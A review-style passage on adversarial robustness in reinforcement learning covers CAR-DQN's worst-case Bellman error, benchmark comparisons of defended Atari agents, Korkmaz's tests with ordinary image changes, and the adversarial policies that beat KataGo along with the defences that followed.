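Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* that an agent with nearly correct values is easy to mislead because ordinary training reduces the average error. That average can be tiny even if there is a bad observation close to every good one.

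Suppose states are numbers between 0 and 1, and the learned values are right except in 50 narrow spikes, evenly spaced 0.02 apart. Each spike is 0.0001 wide and makes the wrong action look best. Only 0.5% of states are affected, so the agent plays almost perfectly. But every state is within 0.01 of a spike, so an adversary that can shift observations by up to $e = 0.01$ can mislead the agent in every state. If the error in each spike is 1, the average error is only 0.005 but the largest is 1, so limiting the largest error rules out the spikes.

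Their agent, CAR-DQN, approximates this by minimising

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \max_{\hat s \in B(s_i)} \big|\,y_i - Q(\hat s, a_i)\,\big|,$$

where $y_i$ is the usual target computed from the true observation. The weights $\alpha_i$ are larger for transitions with larger worst-case errors. With their standard setting, errors of 1 and 3 would get weights of 0.12 and 0.88.

Li and colleagues trained four defended agents for 4.5 million steps each, starting from the same ordinary network. The table shows average scores on *Bank Heist* when the stronger of two attacks alters the observations by one grey level. SA-DQN is Zhang and colleagues' agent with the smoothness penalty.

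| Agent | Normal score | Attacked score | Certified frames | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 1,317 | 0 | 0% | not given |
| SA-DQN | 1,236 | 1,232 | 99.1% | 27 hours |
| RADIAL | 1,342 | 1,342 | 98.2% | 12 hours |
| WocaR | 1,315 | 1,312 | 98.7% | 20 hours |
| CAR-DQN | 1,350 | 1,347 | 97.4% | 14 hours |

All four defences work here, but the best of them differ too little to rank. The averages cover 50 episodes, not repeated training runs. The differences were larger on *Road Runner*, where the ordinary agent's score fell from about 41,500 to 0. Under attack, CAR-DQN scored about 48,000 and SA-DQN about 45,000.

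An ablation suggests that the search for a bad observation matters more than the extra weight on large errors. DQNs trained on the ordinary average error scored 0 on *Road Runner* under attack. Training on the worst observation for each transition, with all transitions weighted equally, raised the score to about 36,700, and giving larger errors more weight added roughly another 11,000. The full comparison between average and largest error therefore makes the case for using the largest error look stronger than it is.

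Li and colleagues also argue that robustness need not reduce ordinary performance. They prove that the best ordinary policy is also the most robust one if no permitted alteration changes which action is truly best. States that violate this assumption should be rare when $e$ is small, but they can be important. For a car close to a wall, an error within the sensor's normal range may determine whether it should turn. Li and colleagues also expect states with tied best actions to be very rare, which is hard to reconcile with the many harmless ties that may explain policy churn in *Pong*.

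A follow-up by Li, Zhang and colleagues, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), restricted the adversary to changes that preserve the best action and extended the method to PPO and simulated robots. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) extends adversarial training to agents that reuse old data. The 2026 work on risk-sensitive agents instead aims to certify lower bounds on performance under attack. These bounds would cover a whole episode rather than the single decision covered by the action gap.

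### Whether fixes for unstable training also help

Correcting maximisation bias does not make an agent robust to altered observations. The undefended Atari agents in both Zhang and colleagues' and Li and colleagues' experiments used Double DQN, and in *Pong* they went from winning 21–0 to losing 0–21 when each pixel could change by one grey level. The robot results show that PPO's clipping was not enough either. Clipping limits how much an update changes the policy for the same observation, but not how much the policy differs between neighbouring observations, which is what an attack exploits.

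Several other fixes were not included in the comparisons above, and there are only theoretical arguments about their effect. Advantage learning widens the action gap, which helps if $L$ does not grow by the same factor. Taking the minimum of two critics does not limit how steeply the trained network's output changes with its input. Layer normalisation can magnify a small difference between observations, because it divides a layer's outputs by their spread, which may be small.

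Spectral normalisation is the most relevant of the training fixes because it limits steepness directly, but the limit may be too loose. If every layer preserved or shrank ordinary (Euclidean) distances, changing all 7,056 pixels by $e$ would still move the input a distance of $84e$, so $L$ could be as high as 84. With $e = 1/255$, the guarantee would require an action gap of about 0.66. Nie and colleagues took the idea further by building an agent on SortNet, a network designed to limit steepness with respect to its input.

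There is better evidence that making an agent less sensitive to small changes in its observations can also improve its normal performance. The smoothness penalty raised PPO's normal return on Humanoid by about a quarter, and one version of it raised DDPG's normal return on Walker2d from 1,870 to 4,540. Zhang and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty but kept the other settings fixed, which gives the penalised agents some advantage. Still, gains this large suggest that steep policies can be a problem during ordinary training too.

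### Ordinary visual changes

A defence against changes of one grey level may give no protection against a slightly tilted camera. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents on images that were blurred, rotated, shifted, compressed, or changed in brightness and contrast. These changes require no access to the agent's network. In *Bank Heist*, shifting the image by one pixel in each direction removed about 98% of an ordinary agent's performance by Korkmaz's measure, as much as an attack computed for that agent. In *James Bond*, the agent scored 70 with a one-pixel shift and 285 under the computed attack.

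Korkmaz chose the strength of each change separately for each game, and some changes were substantial. The contrast setting for *River Raid* would turn black every pixel with a brightness below about 115 out of 255. But most of the changes left the image closer to the original than the computed attacks did, according to a measure of visual similarity based on the features of an image-recognition network.

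Korkmaz reports that agents with certified adversarial training were more vulnerable to several of these changes than ordinary agents were. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Is Neither Robust nor Safe* repeats the finding and adds that agents trained this way generalise less well. Korkmaz wrote both papers, so the second is not independent confirmation.

This is compatible with the good results under attack, because the guarantee covers only the permitted set. Shifting an image by one pixel can turn a pixel at the edge of a white ball from black to white, which is a change of $e = 1$. With $L = 10$, the action gap would have to exceed 20 for the guarantee to hold. That explains why certification doesn't protect against such shifts, but not why defended agents would do worse than ordinary ones.

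Inaccurate action values may partly explain the visual fragility. Korkmaz reported in 2021 that adversarially trained agents learn inaccurate and inconsistent action values. The smoothness penalty could cause this, since it favours a clear lead for the best action whether or not the true values differ. If two actions are worth 1.00 and 0.98, the agent can only produce a required lead of 0.1 by misjudging at least one of them. Where the penalty raises the higher value, bootstrapping passes the overestimate back to earlier states. This mechanism is plausible, but it has not been shown to cause the visual fragility.

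Li and colleagues cite, without disputing, Korkmaz's finding that defended agents remain sensitive to such changes. Their main experiments do not test this finding, because they alter the images by only one grey level. A direct test would compare CAR-DQN and the other defended agents with the ordinary network they started from, using shifted and rotated images.

### A Go program that thought it was winning

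An opponent can also mislead an agent without altering its observations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to play against KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo combines a neural network, which estimates its chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. The adversary made only legal moves and KataGo saw the true board, but the adversary could query KataGo's network while training and playing.

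Wang and colleagues' first adversary caused KataGo to end the game too early. A hand-written rule prevented this, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The researchers then trained a second adversary against the protected program. It led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well beyond human strength. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

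The adversary loses to amateur Go players but beats KataGo because KataGo badly overestimates its own position. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so it probably encountered few such positions in which a wrong estimate would have lost it the game. This resembles the uncorrected errors of an offline agent, although KataGo could collect unlimited games.

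KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring-shaped positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the updated program searching 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly by training new adversaries against each: later versions of the developers' modified training, nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and a transformer network instead of the usual convolutional one.

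| Defence | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause. The nine rounds made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 positions won 4% at 4,096. The one that won 42% at 65,536 needed about a quarter as much computing as the defended program had used in training. But the program kept learning to beat the particular adversaries it had met. To a human player, the new ring-shaped attacks looked much like the old ones and were no harder to stop.

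Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, which limited how many kinds of attack the program could learn from. Tseng and colleagues suggest faster ways of generating varied attacks, or training against a population of different opponents instead of copies of the same program.
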